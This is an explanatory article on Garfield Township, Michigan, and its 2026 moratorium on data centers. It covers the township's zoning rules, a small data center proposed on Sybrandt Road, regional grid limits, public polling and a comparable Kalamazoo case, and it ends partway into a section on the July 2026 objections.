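# Garfield Township, Michigan, and its moratorium on data centers

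## Garfield Township and its zoning rules for data centers

On August 25, 2026, the board of the Charter Township of Garfield, a largely suburban township beside Traverse City in northern Michigan, voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining, which it can extend by six months. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Cryptocurrency mining uses similar banks of machines to earn digital currency. Beth Milligan (2026) reported in *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*, for the local news site The Ticker, that the vote would give the township time to update its zoning and would delay a small data center that an Illinois developer wanted to open on Sybrandt Road.

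### The township

Garfield Township is in Grand Traverse County, in the northwest of Michigan's Lower Peninsula, immediately southwest of Traverse City. It covers 26.7 square miles of land and had 19,499 residents in the 2020 census, more than any other municipality in the northern Lower Peninsula, including Traverse City. It has been a charter township since 1977, which gives it somewhat wider powers than an ordinary Michigan township.

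Six townships in Michigan are named Garfield, and two of them have been in the news about data centers. The 2026 moratorium is unrelated to the Garfield Township in Kalkaska County, the next county east, which had 984 residents in 2020. On November 17, 2025, a crowd gathered in that township's hall near Fife Lake to question Matt Rine, a Traverse City geologist who hoped to bring a data center to the Kalkaska area. Interlochen Public Radio's *‘Y’all should stop’* (2025) gives the venue only as the Garfield Township Hall in Fife Lake, which a reader could easily think is in the Traverse City suburb. Wheeler and Dunlap's *Data center opposition represents “fight to unite the working class”* places it in Kalkaska County.

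Some of the charter township's industrial land lies off Cass Road, near a Sara Lee plant and a substation of Traverse City Light & Power, the city's electric utility. By February 2026 the township had also rezoned a far bigger tract, the nearly 171-acre Oleson Foundation property at US-31 and Rennie School Road, for a mix of industrial, commercial and apartment uses, according to *Garfield Township Officials Talk Food Trucks, Data Centers, Trails, Development & More* (Milligan, 2026). Cherryland Electric Cooperative plans a new headquarters on about 40 of those acres.

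### Who decides what

Michigan townships get their zoning power from a 2006 state law, the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. In Garfield, the township board, made up of the elected supervisor, clerk, treasurer and trustees, makes the final decision on zoning rules. Seven members voted when the board adopted Garfield Township's *Master Plan* (2024), the long-range policy that zoning decisions should follow. Joe McManus was supervisor at the time of the moratorium.

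The appointed planning commission recommends zoning changes to the board, which can accept or refuse them, and decides applications for special use permits itself. Chris DeGood chaired the commission in July 2026, as Vivian La of Interlochen Public Radio reported. One of its members, Molly Agostinelli, was also an elected trustee on the board. The planning staff, under director John Sych and his deputy, Stephen Hannon, handles everyday review along with a zoning administrator, who issues permits.

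Garfield Township's *Zoning Ordinance Article 4* sorts zoning decisions by how much judgment they require. A legislative decision changes policy, for instance by amending the ordinance. A quasi-judicial decision applies discretionary standards to a particular property after a hearing on the facts. An administrative decision applies the ordinance's standards to an application, and an official can make it without a hearing. Much of the argument over data centers in 2026 was about which type of decision a new data center should require.

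### One application, three routes

The ordinance divides the township into 15 base districts, most of them residential or commercial. A chart covers nearly all of these districts and shows where each recognized use is allowed. R marks a use allowed by right, which the township must approve if it meets the written standards. SUP marks a use that needs a special use permit, and SC marks a use that the township permits once it meets specific conditions. A blank means that the district does not allow the use.

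An owner who wants to fill an empty warehouse with servers can file an administrative site plan with the planning director if the chart has an R for that use in that district. The plan is a set of drawings and documents showing how the property will look and operate. Staff have ten working days to determine whether it is complete. If they return it with comments, the owner has thirty days to respond or obtain an extension before the township closes the file. Once the plan is complete, the director approves it, denies it or attaches conditions. The owner then applies to the zoning administrator for a land use permit, which is required even for a change of use inside an existing building. The administrator has fifteen working days to decide on a complete application, which counts as approved if the deadline passes without a decision.

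This route includes no public hearing. Planning commissioners have little say, as Milligan explained in *We Ought to Be Ready* (2026), because staff normally handle the review. Approval "by right" still involves some judgment. The site plan standards require adequate water, sewer and fire protection. They also require a design that minimizes adverse effects on neighbors, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a plan does that. The director may also refer a plan to the planning commission for a decision. Any use that would generate 500 or more vehicle trips a day needs a fuller document, called a site development plan, though a building with many servers and few workers seems unlikely to reach that number.

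In a district where the chart has SUP, the same warehouse needs a special use permit. The owner submits a site development plan, and the application goes to the planning commission once the planning director has certified it as substantially complete. The commission gives public notice and holds at least one hearing, at which anyone may present evidence. Under Article 4, "no inherent right exists" to a special use permit, and the owner must show that the project meets eleven requirements. For example, noise, vibration and glare must not disturb the neighbors. Roads and sewers must already exist or be provided without excessive cost to the public, and the public interest in the project must outweigh the individual interests it harms.

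The commission can refuse the permit or attach conditions stricter than the ordinance's usual requirements, such as larger setbacks or limits on noise and operating hours. After a refusal, the owner must wait a year before making the same request again. Drive-through restaurants and daycares commonly go through the same procedure.

If the chart has a blank, the owner must first have the land rezoned or the chart amended. The planning commission holds a hearing and reports to the township board. The county planning commission has up to thirty days to comment. The board then holds its own hearing and votes. If the board approves the change, the owner can apply but still needs an approved site plan.

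### The industrial districts

Before the moratorium, Garfield Township allowed data centers by right in two districts. Its *Zoning Ordinance Article 3* lists "Data Center and Computer Operations" as a use by right in the I-G and I-L districts and does not list it for any other district. *Garfield Township Tees Up Data Center Moratorium; Incomplete Application Submitted for Project* (Milligan, 2026) calls these districts General Industrial and Limited Industrial, but their official titles are General Mixed-Use Industrial Business and Limited Mixed-Use Industrial Business.

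The district names are a little misleading, since the "limited" district allows heavier uses than the general (I-G) district. The limited district allows heavy manufacturing by right, and junk yards and gravel pits by special use permit, while the general district allows kennels and veterinary hospitals. The rules for data centers were the same in both. Car washes and crematoriums need a special use permit in either district. A proposal for an ordinary office in the I-G district would have had to go before the planning commission, but staff would have handled one for a data center.

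The same dimensional rules apply in both districts. Buildings may be up to 35 feet tall, with some exceptions. Lots must be at least 150 feet wide, and buildings must be set back at least 40 feet from the front lot line, 15 feet from each side and 20 feet from the rear. There is no minimum lot area and no limit on how much of the lot buildings may cover, so a data center could be as large as its parcel allowed.

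In both districts, applicants must design their sites to limit the noise, heat, fumes and vibration that cross the property line. Before approving a use likely to bother the neighbors, the reviewing body must find that the applicant has made "reasonable attempts" to do so. It must also take account of "generally acceptable industrial impacts." Because the rule sets no decibel limit, a director could have asked for quieter fans but would have had trouble showing that the proposed ones were too loud.

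A site plan must show that certain services are available, including roads, police, fire protection, water, sewers, drainage, refuse disposal and schools. Electricity is not on the list, although it is what a data center needs most. The list is open-ended, so a reviewer could perhaps have raised the subject anyway.

The planning director may waive some or all of the site plan standards when an applicant moves a new use into a lawful existing building and makes no physical changes to the outside of the site. Few data centers would qualify, because their backup generators and transformers usually stand outdoors. Special uses would still need their permit, so reclassifying data centers as special uses would also have prevented them from avoiding review through this waiver.

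### What counted as a data center

Garfield Township's *Zoning Ordinance Article 2* defines a data center and computer operation as "a facility used to house computer systems and association components" (presumably a slip for "associated"), "such as telecommunications and storage systems." The definition does not mention floor area, electrical load or type of cooling, and it does not distinguish between a company that keeps its own records and one that rents out computing to others. A shed full of cryptocurrency machines would seem to fit as well. The server closet in a dentist's office presumably does not, but only because it is an accessory use, the ordinance's term for a side activity that makes up no more than half of what happens on a site.

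Such a broad definition is a problem because it covers facilities of very different sizes. Developers and utilities usually measure a data center by its electricity draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate of use, equal to about 670 space heaters of 1,500 watts each running at once. In an hour, those heaters would use about one megawatt-hour. The smallest data centers are server rooms that serve a single organization and "edge" facilities, which are small sites close to the people who use them. Williamstown Township (2026), in Michigan's Ingham County, drafted separate and lighter rules for such places when they draw less than 150 kilowatts (0.15 MW), the equivalent of 100 heaters.

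Rush County (2026), in Indiana, set much higher limits for its lowest tier, which covers facilities under 50,000 square feet or under 5 MW. Local governments therefore don't agree on what counts as "small," and a facility in one government's lowest tier could draw more than thirty times the power that another allows in its small class.

Hyperscale data centers are the largest class and usually draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Some data centers now cover more than a million square feet. The hyperscale campus that Rine had in mind for Kalkaska would have been roughly 1,000 MW, on 1,440 acres of state land, according to Milligan (2025), in *Data Center Explored for Kalkaska*. Its 1,000 MW would have been nearly 7,000 times the ceiling for Williamstown Township's small class. Michigan had no hyperscale center in operation in August 2026. The state had about 75 data centers, all of them smaller,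 and a hyperscale one was under development in the southeast, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Garfield Township puts a 1-year ban on data centers, cryptocurrency mining* (2026).

Garfield's local example of a data center is very different from a hyperscale campus. Traverse City Area Public Schools owns a building on Cass Road that it calls the Sabin Data Center. Milligan (2025), in *TCAPS Updates*, reported that the school district approved about $4.6 million of work there in 2025, mainly to make room for its administrative offices. The plans included an addition of some 3,300 square feet for 13 or 14 more offices. Under the ordinance's wording, the part of this building that holds the school district's servers is the same land use as a gigawatt campus. In the I-G and I-L zoning districts, both would have started with an administrative site plan submitted to the planning director.

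Garfield would not have had enough land for the biggest projects, whatever its ordinance allowed. Agostinelli told her fellow planning commissioners in July 2026 that she did not believe a hyperscale center could come to the township, for lack of available land. She is probably right about a campus on the Kalkaska scale, which would cover about a twelfth of the township. A single very large building is harder to rule out. A million square feet on one floor takes about 23 acres, and the Oleson property has more than 100 acres beyond Cherryland's share, though its zoning terms and the power supply might well exclude such a project. Agostinelli was more concerned about projects between these and smaller ones. "We want to make sure we're covered on that medium size," she said, according to Milligan's report of the meeting.

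## Autumn 2025 to May 2026: northern Michigan starts to prepare

### The Kalkaska proposal

Kalkaska County argued about data centers before Garfield Township did. During 2025 Matt Rine, the Traverse City geologist, sought support for a 1,000 MW campus there. His company, Rocklocker, works on capturing carbon emissions, and he wanted the campus to have its own natural gas power plant that would capture and store its carbon dioxide. He said air cooling would keep the campus's water use low. No technology company had signed on. Rine meant to agree on terms with residents first and then present them to developers, who could "take it or leave it," as he told Interlochen Public Radio (2025) in September.

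The county commission, the Kalkaska Township board and the sheriff's office all wrote letters supporting the campus, Milligan reported. Rine estimated that it would bring in more than $40 million a year in tax revenue, even after the tax breaks that any technology company would probably want. Opponents had started a website and a petition before the first public forum. Heather Smith of The Watershed Center Grand Traverse Bay, a conservation group, warned that some data centers draw heavily on groundwater and that paving hundreds of acres sends more stormwater into streams.

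Rine also had no land. The 1,440 acres he wanted belonged to the state, and in July 2025 the Michigan Department of Natural Resources had refused to sell them and told him it considered the matter closed. In its letter, the department cited "strong opposition from conservation stakeholders" and noted that no legislator had written in support. Rine set out to win over residents, hoping that legislators would follow and that the department would then change its mind.

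The developer of the proposed Kalkaska data center held his first forum near Fife Lake on Monday, November 17, and it drew an overflow crowd. He held a second on Wednesday, then canceled the third and dropped the project on Thursday. Legislators said publicly that week that the project would not happen on state land, according to Milligan (2025), in *Developer Pulls Plug on Kalkaska Data Center*. Rine said his group had listened to the public, but he also complained that anonymous threats to Rocklocker staff and their families had cut the discussion short, as reported in Interlochen Public Radio's *Public backlash, threats end data center plans in Kalkaska* (2025).

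Residents did stop the data center, and people in the region tend to remember it that way, but the developer had no tenant and the landowner had already turned him down. The case is weak evidence that residents could stop a project on private land with the right zoning. In Garfield's industrial districts, staff could approve a data center without a hearing, so residents might not have had a public meeting where they could object.

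### Garfield and East Bay in February 2026

Garfield's planning commission discussed data centers in February 2026. Planning Director John Sych told the commissioners that the township's rules predated data centers of the "intensity" and "scale" that companies were now building, and that the township might want to reconsider allowing them by right. He suggested requiring a special use permit and adding some standards specific to data centers. "I don't think it'll be hard for us to put together," he said, according to Milligan.

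Sych also worried about decommissioning, or what happens to a site after its operator leaves. He reasoned that computing equipment will probably become more efficient, so a building sized for today's machines could end up far too big. He compared this to the empty big-box stores that retailers have left behind. A township has little bargaining power over cleanup once the operator has gone, which is a reason to settle the terms in the original permit.

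He compared the possible scale to the Amazon warehouse in nearby Blair Township, which is smaller than the company's warehouses elsewhere but still a large project for the area. He did not predict a giant campus. Commissioner John Racine supported the change. He wanted the township to be ready and "not in the reactive mode."

East Bay Township, on the other side of Traverse City, did not list data centers in any district of its zoning ordinance. Claire Karner, the township's planning and zoning director, said an applicant could still argue that a data center was similar to uses already listed for the industrial district. East Bay had 260 acres of vacant industrial land, mostly around Hammond Road, with more than 200 of those acres in four parcels. Karner told the planning commission that limited access to power and the need to protect the Mitchell Creek watershed would constrain those sites.

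East Bay's commissioners asked whether they could ban data centers. Karner advised against it because courts generally expect communities to allow a land use that meets a need, though communities may regulate it. Karner listed requirements that other places had imposed, including noise and traffic studies, environmental impact assessments and decommissioning plans. The commissioners backed Karner's plan to draft standards alongside Garfield, whose wording would "probably be transferable."

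On February 25, Garfield's trustees and planning commissioners held their annual joint meeting. Data centers drew more public comment than anything else on the agenda. More than half a dozen residents spoke, most of them to voice concerns or ask for tight regulation. Planning commissioner Cara Eule called for "guardrails" and openness about projects, since data centers use far more resources than most other businesses.

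The trustees agreed that data centers should need a special use permit. They also discussed a moratorium, a temporary halt on applications until the township updated its ordinance. Sych thought a moratorium might not be necessary. He said Garfield had "not been approached by anybody" but promised the officials a recommendation, Milligan reported.

Sych's argument had some merit, because a moratorium matters only if somebody applies before the new rules are in place. But Garfield could not change its rules very quickly, since amending the ordinance takes hearings and a county review. Until the board's final vote, any owner of industrial land could apply under the old rules, and the township was counting on nobody doing so.

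### Would a large developer come north?

The first question in the Quello Center's *Data Center Community Assessment* (2026), a Michigan State University checklist for local officials, is about electricity. It covers whether the local utility can deliver 10 MW and 100 MW of new power within two years, and whether high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity in bulk between power plants and substations, run within several miles of a suitable site. A large project far from such a line may have to wait years for a new one.

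Northern Michigan does poorly by this measure. La and Rowlader (2026), in *How easily could a big data center set up in northern Michigan?*, an analysis for Interlochen Public Radio, found that the region has few high-voltage connections and that planned grid upgrades stop short of the area north of Ludington, a Lake Michigan port about 70 miles southwest of Traverse City. One planned 345-kilovolt line will connect Ludington to three substations in the middle of the Lower Peninsula, according to the State of Michigan (2026). That will do little directly for Traverse City. A director at Cherryland Electric Cooperative also had doubts about a big data center coming to the region.

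The region has plenty of land, low property taxes and fiber-optic cable for moving data. The Quello Center judges that water is rarely a hard limit in Michigan, although a particular creek or aquifer may be vulnerable. The cool climate also helps, since outside air can do some of the cooling.

Rine had called Kalkaska a "bullseye," partly because of its high-power lines. This conflicts less with La and Rowlader's findings than it seems to, because a campus with its own gas plant needs much less power from the grid. Kalkaska also had gas storage. But Rine saw the distance from existing data center hubs as a handicap, since he thought it would take at least 1,000 acres to draw a technology company "all the way to northern Michigan."

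None of this would necessarily deter a smaller project. A 10 MW data center needs a tenth of the power in the checklist's harder test and may be able to use an existing substation. Michigan's electric cooperatives also could not turn it away just for being a data center. MECA, the cooperatives' state association, explains in *Data Centers and the Cooperative Approach* that they have a duty to serve new customers in their territories. The weak grid therefore offered some protection against a hyperscale campus but little against the medium-sized projects that Agostinelli later worried about.

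La and Rowlader found no public proposals in the region as of June 2026. Some projects may not show up in public proposals, because developers often approach local officials before anyone else hears of their plans. Bridge Michigan pointed this out in late 2025, when it counted at least 10 Michigan communities with hyperscale proposals. In spring 2026, CLOSUP, a University of Michigan policy center, asked local governments about such approaches. In the northern Lower Peninsula, 65% answered that they neither had a large data center nor had been approached about one, compared with 64% statewide, according to CLOSUP's *Jurisdiction has not been approached regarding the potential siting*.

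If the grid were keeping developers away, the northern figure should have been noticeably higher, as it was in the Upper Peninsula (76%). The survey gives some reason to think that developers were at least making inquiries, although the other 35% of northern responses may include officials who did not know, and an inquiry takes a developer very little effort.

### Tax exemptions and Saline Township

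In December 2024, Michigan exempted large data centers from its sales and use taxes, which made the state more attractive to hyperscale developers, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a public policy research group. The sales tax is 6%, and the use tax covers purchases on which the buyer has not paid sales tax, such as many from other states. An exempt company that bought $1 billion worth of servers would save $60 million, and would save again when it replaced them.

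To qualify, a project must create 30 jobs that pay at least 150% of the local median wage. Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) quotes the news site Planet Detroit as reporting that the exemptions could cost the state $90 million by 2065. That seems low, because at a 6% tax rate the state would forgo $90 million on $1.5 billion of purchases, and one hyperscale campus could buy more than that. Supporters of the exemption could fairly reply that some of these campuses would otherwise have gone to another state and paid Michigan nothing.

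The best-known project is in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, about 200 miles from Garfield. It has a 250-acre site and is part of Stargate, a data center program led by OpenAI and Oracle (Michigan Public, *Massive data center project announced for Michigan*, 2025). The township at first refused to rezone the land, then settled after the developer sued, and the plans went ahead. When Governor Gretchen Whitmer confirmed the project in October 2025, she called it the largest investment in Michigan's history. Davidson (2025), writing for the Michigan Advance, reported promises of 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 permanent jobs on site. The number of permanent jobs would be unusually high, since most data centers employ between 10 and 100 people, according to Planet Detroit.

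Rine told Interlochen Public Radio that he had gone to the public early to avoid a fight like the one in Saline Township, where residents were opposing a project that was already far along.

### The spread of moratoriums

By the time Garfield's trustees discussed a moratorium, many other communities already had one. WKAR (2026), the public broadcaster in East Lansing, counted at least 19 on February 20. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that gives dates for most of its entries, similarly lists about 20 places that had acted by then, 13 of them since New Year's Day.

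The most recent dated count is from June 29, 2026, when at least 52 communities had enacted moratoriums, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*, which does not explain how it arrived at the number. Such counts depend heavily on what they include. At the end of April, *Michigan Moratoria* had 34 entries, while a tally by the news outlet MLive stood at 51. The entries in *Michigan Moratoria* include a tribal government, a water utility and a request from Detroit's city council that the mayor had not yet acted on. The safest conclusion is that the total more than doubled between February and June but was still a small fraction of Michigan's more than 1,700 townships, cities and villages.

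Several of the moratoriums were in the north. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, adopted one in June 2025 after a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in nearby Dafter Township. Hayes Township, near Charlevoix, adopted one two weeks before Garfield's joint meeting because officials were concerned about what might replace the former Big Rock Point nuclear plant. By June, La and Rowlader also listed Stronach Township, near Manistee, and Green Lake Township, in the same county as Garfield.

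Hayes and at least six other places in the inventory had no application to consider when they acted. Their officials had evidently weighed the question Sych raised in February and reached the opposite conclusion. Lyon Township, in the Detroit suburbs, shows the risk of waiting. It adopted a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, too late to affect Project Flex, a 1.8-million-square-foot data center campus it had already approved.

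The Citizens Research Council of Michigan argued that moratoriums are unnecessary for smaller, traditional data centers. Hospitals, universities and companies already run many of these, perhaps hundreds across the state, and most look like office buildings. The objection is fairly strong in Garfield's case, because the ordinance's definition of a data center had no minimum size.

State politicians were under pressure too. By late June, members of the Michigan Senate had proposed a one-year statewide moratorium, and separate bills would have put stricter requirements on data center projects.

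### Public opinion

A few weeks before residents came to Garfield's joint meeting, the Glengariff Group telephoned 600 registered Michigan voters for the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Voter Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds had no position on data centers, a quarter were opposed and 5% were in favor, according to Eggert (2026), in *Voters Are Chilly Toward Data Centers, Poll Shows*. The survey ran from January 27 to February 2 and had a margin of error of four percentage points.

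By September, the poll numbers were very different. *Poll finds widespread opposition to more data centers* (Arney, 2026) reported that the polling firm EPIC-MRA found 62% of voters opposed to data center developments in Michigan, with 50% strongly opposed. In Michigan State University's annual State of the State Survey, 70% opposed the construction of hyperscale data centers in their communities, and more than half thought such centers were bad for the environment or the economy, according to The Alpena News' *Data center tensions simmer across the state* (2026). The newspaper did not give the sample size or the exact question. *Two in three Michigan residents oppose data centers, IPPSR poll finds* (Roth, 2026) reported slightly lower opposition to data centers in general, from the same university institute.

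Opposition almost certainly grew during the year, but probably by less than the jump from 25% to 62% or 70% suggests. People tend to object more to a large project in their own community than to an industry in general, and more people answer "no position" when a poll makes that easy. The Michigan State figure for hyperscale centers is also a poor guide to opinion on a few racks of servers in an existing warehouse.

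A poll by Progress Michigan, a liberal advocacy group, has a bigger problem with wording. It found that 60% of 748 respondents supported a moratorium in their own community. Another question described data centers as a drain on water and a likely cause of higher utility bills. That question also credited Saline Township's residents with blocking a data center that in fact went ahead.

CLOSUP asked local officials how most of their residents would feel about a new large data center in or near the community. Among township officials, 62% expected strong opposition, 17% expected some opposition, and only 2% expected any support, according to CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*. French (2026) reported in *Survey*, for Bridge Michigan, that most local officials had themselves come to view the projects negatively and wanted the state to do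 more about them. By October 2, both major-party candidates for Michigan's open U.S. Senate seat, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and Republican Mike Rogers, had called for local moratoriums.

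## June and July 2026: a developer proposes a small data center

In February, Planning Director John Sych told Garfield's officials that nobody had approached the township about a data center. On June 23, Tom Cervenka of Cervenka Development Partners, an Illinois company, spoke during public comment at a township board meeting about a "low-intensity, environmentally conscious data center" near Cass Road. He asked the trustees to distinguish between "large hyperscale campuses and smaller adaptive reuse projects" like his, according to Milligan (2026), in *Garfield Township Approves Food Truck Ordinance, Commons Trail/Water Tank Contracts*. Adaptive reuse means converting an existing building to a new use.

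Cervenka had good reason to speak up early. The township had already scheduled a July 8 hearing on an enabling amendment, a change to its zoning ordinance that would set out how to adopt any moratorium, and a moratorium on data centers could follow within weeks. Township Manager Chris Barsheff said staff had discussed the project with Cervenka but had not yet received a formal application.

### The building on Sybrandt Road

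Cervenka filed a site plan application in July, and The Ticker obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request. It covers two industrial parcels at 2325 and 2357 Sybrandt Road, totaling 3.45 acres near the Sara Lee plant. Some reports place the project on Cass Road, because Sybrandt Road runs off it. The school district's Sabin Data Center, which is on Cass Road, is unrelated.

Cervenka planned to fill the existing industrial building with servers, network equipment, electrical gear and backup batteries. The building would not expand, and the driveways and parking would stay much the same. Outside, Cervenka would add emergency generators, transformers and other electrical and mechanical equipment. Milligan reported that the application described the project as a "low-impact industrial use."

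The planning director can waive site plan standards when the outside of a site stays the same, but the outdoor equipment seems to rule out a waiver. The applicant promised to enclose any rooftop equipment in screens that would block sound and hide it from view. In the passage Milligan quoted, the promise does not cover equipment on the ground, where generators and transformers usually stand.

Cervenka described the cooling in three slightly different ways. In June he told trustees that the building would use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid and so does not need a constant supply of water. The July application said the building would use no water for cooling, only for toilets and fire suppression. Documents that Cervenka sent out in August again described a closed loop, with "minimal municipal water demand."

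These descriptions may all refer to the same design, since an operator can fill a loop once and then cool the liquid with fans. But some data centers with closed loops indoors still evaporate water outdoors to remove heat. Engineering drawings would have shown which kind Cervenka intended, but the application did not include any.

### The power supply

Cervenka told trustees that Traverse City Light & Power had confirmed the substation next to the site had 20 MW of existing capacity available. He said this was enough for the project and would not affect the utility's other customers. He also expected the project to earn money for the city's utility, though that money would not go to the township's budget.

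Brandie Ekren, the utility's executive director, confirmed to The Ticker that the site was next to the Cass Road substation and that the utility had enough energy for the project as proposed. In Milligan's account, the 20 MW figure and the assurance about other customers come only from Cervenka. Ekren called him a "speculative customer," presumably meaning that he had made inquiries but had not committed to buying power. The utility would want a "customized agreement" with him to make sure it could serve the project, so the supply depended partly on a future contract.

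Cervenka said 20 MW of capacity was available, but his project might have needed much less. If it used all 20 MW around the clock, it would consume about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 16,000 average American homes. The township has fewer than 20,000 people.

The proposed data center would be small compared with the campus that Rine wanted in Kalkaska, which was fifty times the size. It would still be four times the 5 MW limit in Rush County's lowest tier, and twice the 10 MW in the easier of the Quello Center's two tests of a local grid. The site was small, but the project could easily have been one of the "medium size" data centers that Molly Agostinelli, the trustee on the planning commission, wanted the new rules to cover.

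### No named tenant

Published accounts of the project do not name a tenant or say that the servers would run AI. The application refers only to a "modern data processing facility," and in August Cervenka called the project a "high-reliability digital infrastructure facility." The batteries and generators suggest customers who need uninterrupted service, which makes cryptocurrency mining less likely, since miners can usually shut down for a while.

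At 20 MW, the building could have held ordinary business servers, AI chips or a mixture. Second Wave Media's *From cannabis to AI*, an article about a similar project in Kalamazoo, quotes the International Energy Agency as saying that traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW.

Baxtel's *Cervenka Development Partners*, a trade directory entry, describes the company as a commercial real estate firm that finds land, obtains approvals, builds and creates space for tenants. If Cervenka planned to do that here, somebody else would have run the servers and would probably have had a say in the cooling and backup power. Cervenka could promise quiet equipment and low water use in good faith, but a later tenant might want something different. The township would have needed to write the promises into an approval to be sure of them.

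### The incomplete application

Cervenka deliberately left some documents out of the application, including the detailed engineering, lighting and landscaping plans that Garfield requires for a site plan review. He wrote that he would supply them before construction, and that he was applying "solely to establish the proposed land use and obtain the necessary zoning approvals."

Developers often work in this order because detailed engineering is expensive and they want to know first whether they can use the land at all. This makes particular sense when a property needs rezoning. But Garfield's ordinance already allowed data centers by right in industrial districts, so the township had no separate decision to make about the land use. It only had to check the details of the site, and Cervenka wanted to postpone those details.

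Sych told The Ticker that the process does not work that way and that the township could not consider approving the application until it was complete. The staff were still finishing their completeness review when Milligan reported this on July 24. Cervenka did not respond to The Ticker's request for comment.

Sych read the rules in the ordinary way. Without engineering plans, a planning director could not judge whether a data center's drainage was adequate or whether its design kept noise away from the neighbors. The timing also suited the township, which was preparing a moratorium. Cervenka may have wanted something on file before the rules changed, but it is unclear whether an incomplete filing could give him any legal protection.

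The township was somewhat lucky, because if Cervenka had arrived in June with a full set of drawings, the staff would have had to review them under the existing rules, with no public hearing. Officials had accepted this risk in February.

### What the planning commission knew on July 8

People filled the planning commission's hearing on July 8 to support a temporary ban on data centers, as La reported in *Garfield Township inches closer to a possible data center moratorium* (2026). Chris DeGood, who chaired the commission, said there was no data center proposal. Interlochen Public Radio's *Data center opposition strong in Garfield Township* (2026) also mentions "no proposals on the table" in its summary. Sixteen days later, The Ticker reported that the township had an application.

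DeGood was probably right in the formal sense. Barsheff had said in late June that no application existed, and the staff had not finished their completeness review by July 24. If they were meeting their deadline of ten working days, the application reached them around July 10 or later, after the hearing.

There was already a proposal in the everyday sense. Cervenka had described his project at a public meeting two weeks earlier, talked with township staff and discussed electricity with the utility. The Ticker had reported on it. A resident who heard on July 8 that there was no proposal, and then read about the application on July 24, could reasonably have felt misled, even if DeGood meant only that nobody had filed anything. It would have been clearer to say that a developer was interested but had not applied.

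### Cervenka's letters in August

Cervenka kept trying to persuade the township while it prepared the moratorium. Before the board's vote on August 25, he sent trustees documents that he also shared with The Ticker. In them, he repeated that the project was not a hyperscale development and would use existing roads and utilities, and he promised sound screening and landscaping.

In a conciliatory letter, Cervenka wrote that he understood why residents wanted to be cautious and that "trust must be earned through transparency, responsiveness, and follow-through," Milligan reported. He listed noise, water, traffic, appearance and compatibility with nearby homes among the concerns that had shaped the design. In an email to Interlochen Public Radio, he said the project would generate "very limited traffic" and include "specific noise, screening, and mitigation commitments." Neither news outlet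 reported a decibel limit or a maximum electrical load, commitments that a township could enforce.

His request for different treatment had some merit. Reusing a building avoids clearing land, and even a 20 MW data center on 3.45 acres would affect its neighbors very differently from a thousand-acre campus. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan had also argued that smaller, traditional data centers do not need a moratorium. Deputy Planning Director Stephen Hannon disagreed at the planning commission's July 22 meeting, saying that "even the small data centers still have impacts."

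Garfield would also have had trouble writing the exemption. Its ordinance defined data centers of every size the same way, so trustees would have had to decide what counted as small before the staff had studied the question. Exempting all data centers in reused buildings would not have limited their noise or power use.

The moratorium that trustees adopted on August 25 put the project on hold for at least a year. Cervenka had not completed his application by then. He did not answer when The Ticker asked that day whether he would drop the project or resubmit it once the moratorium ended. In earlier emails, he had said he was following the discussions and would welcome a chance to work with the township on its future standards.

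### A similar building in Kalamazoo

Kalamazoo, a city in southwest Michigan, faced a similar proposal the same summer. Harbor Farmz, a cannabis company, had built a 32,850-square-foot growing and processing facility in the Milwood neighborhood in 2020. The company's chief executive, Michael Ward, told The Kalamazoo Gazette that low wholesale cannabis prices had since made the building uneconomic, according to MJBizDaily's *Are AI data centers coming for cannabis cultivation real estate?* Ward put it on the market as a potential data center.

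An indoor cannabis farm is a fairly natural candidate for this because its lamps and air conditioning already need a heavy electrical connection. The building drew about 1 MW and could eventually draw up to 15 MW, according to Second Wave Media. At 15 MW, that would be like running a 1,500-watt space heater on about every three square feet of floor. The outside of the building might barely change while its power use rose fifteenfold, so reuse alone is a poor test of whether a project is small. Floor area can also mislead, since the building is well under the 50,000 square feet in Rush County's lowest tier, but 15 MW is three times that tier's 5 MW limit.

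Ward was more open about AI than Cervenka. McNeill (2026), in *Data center moratorium on Kalamazoo city commission agenda tonight*, described the plan as an AI inference center, which runs finished AI models to answer users' requests rather than training new ones. McNeill noted that such a center uses less power and water than a big data center but can still be noisy.

The zoning was also similar. Ward asked the city in March whether the building could become a small data center, and the city decided it could without a rezoning. FOX 17's *'Bait and switch'* quotes the city as saying it interpreted its ordinance to treat a data center as an "Industrial, Intensive" use, which the district allowed. Garfield's ordinance listed data centers by name, so Cervenka did not need such an interpretation. One Kalamazoo neighbor told the station that the change from cannabis to computing felt like "a bait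 and switch."

Ward did not get as far as Cervenka. Nobody had applied to develop the property when Kalamazoo's city commission took up a moratorium on August 17. After residents spoke for almost three hours, mostly against data centers, the commission voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium, according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo City Commission passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

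Jobs played a bigger part in Kalamazoo's debate, because Harbor Farmz had about 30 employees and said a sale would let it keep them. Commissioner Jeanne Hess was "torn" and voted yes "with apologies" to the employees. Vice Mayor Drew Duncan told the company that the public had no duty to rescue a business that had not made a profit in six years. Commissioner Chris Praedel objected to the location, which is between the city's two most populous neighborhoods.

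Kalamazoo acted eight days before Garfield but in the opposite order, adopting its moratorium by resolution and only then moving to write it into the zoning code. A city planner said this would make sure the moratorium was enforceable (McNeill, *Kalamazoo city commission approves data center moratorium*, 2026). The commission scheduled its final vote for October 5, and the one-year period was to restart from that approval (McNeill, *Kalamazoo city commission to hold final vote on data center moratorium tonight*, 2026). Restarting it would add about seven weeks to the wait for anyone who wanted to convert the Harbor Farmz building.

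## July 2026: the objections and the evidence

At the Garfield planning commission's July 22 meeting, Deputy Planning Director Stephen Hannon listed the concerns behind a possible moratorium on data centers. Milligan reported that they were energy use, the effects on water and sewer services, noise, and economic benefits that fall short of what developers promise. Residents had raised similar objections two weeks earlier, and many worried about water, according to La.

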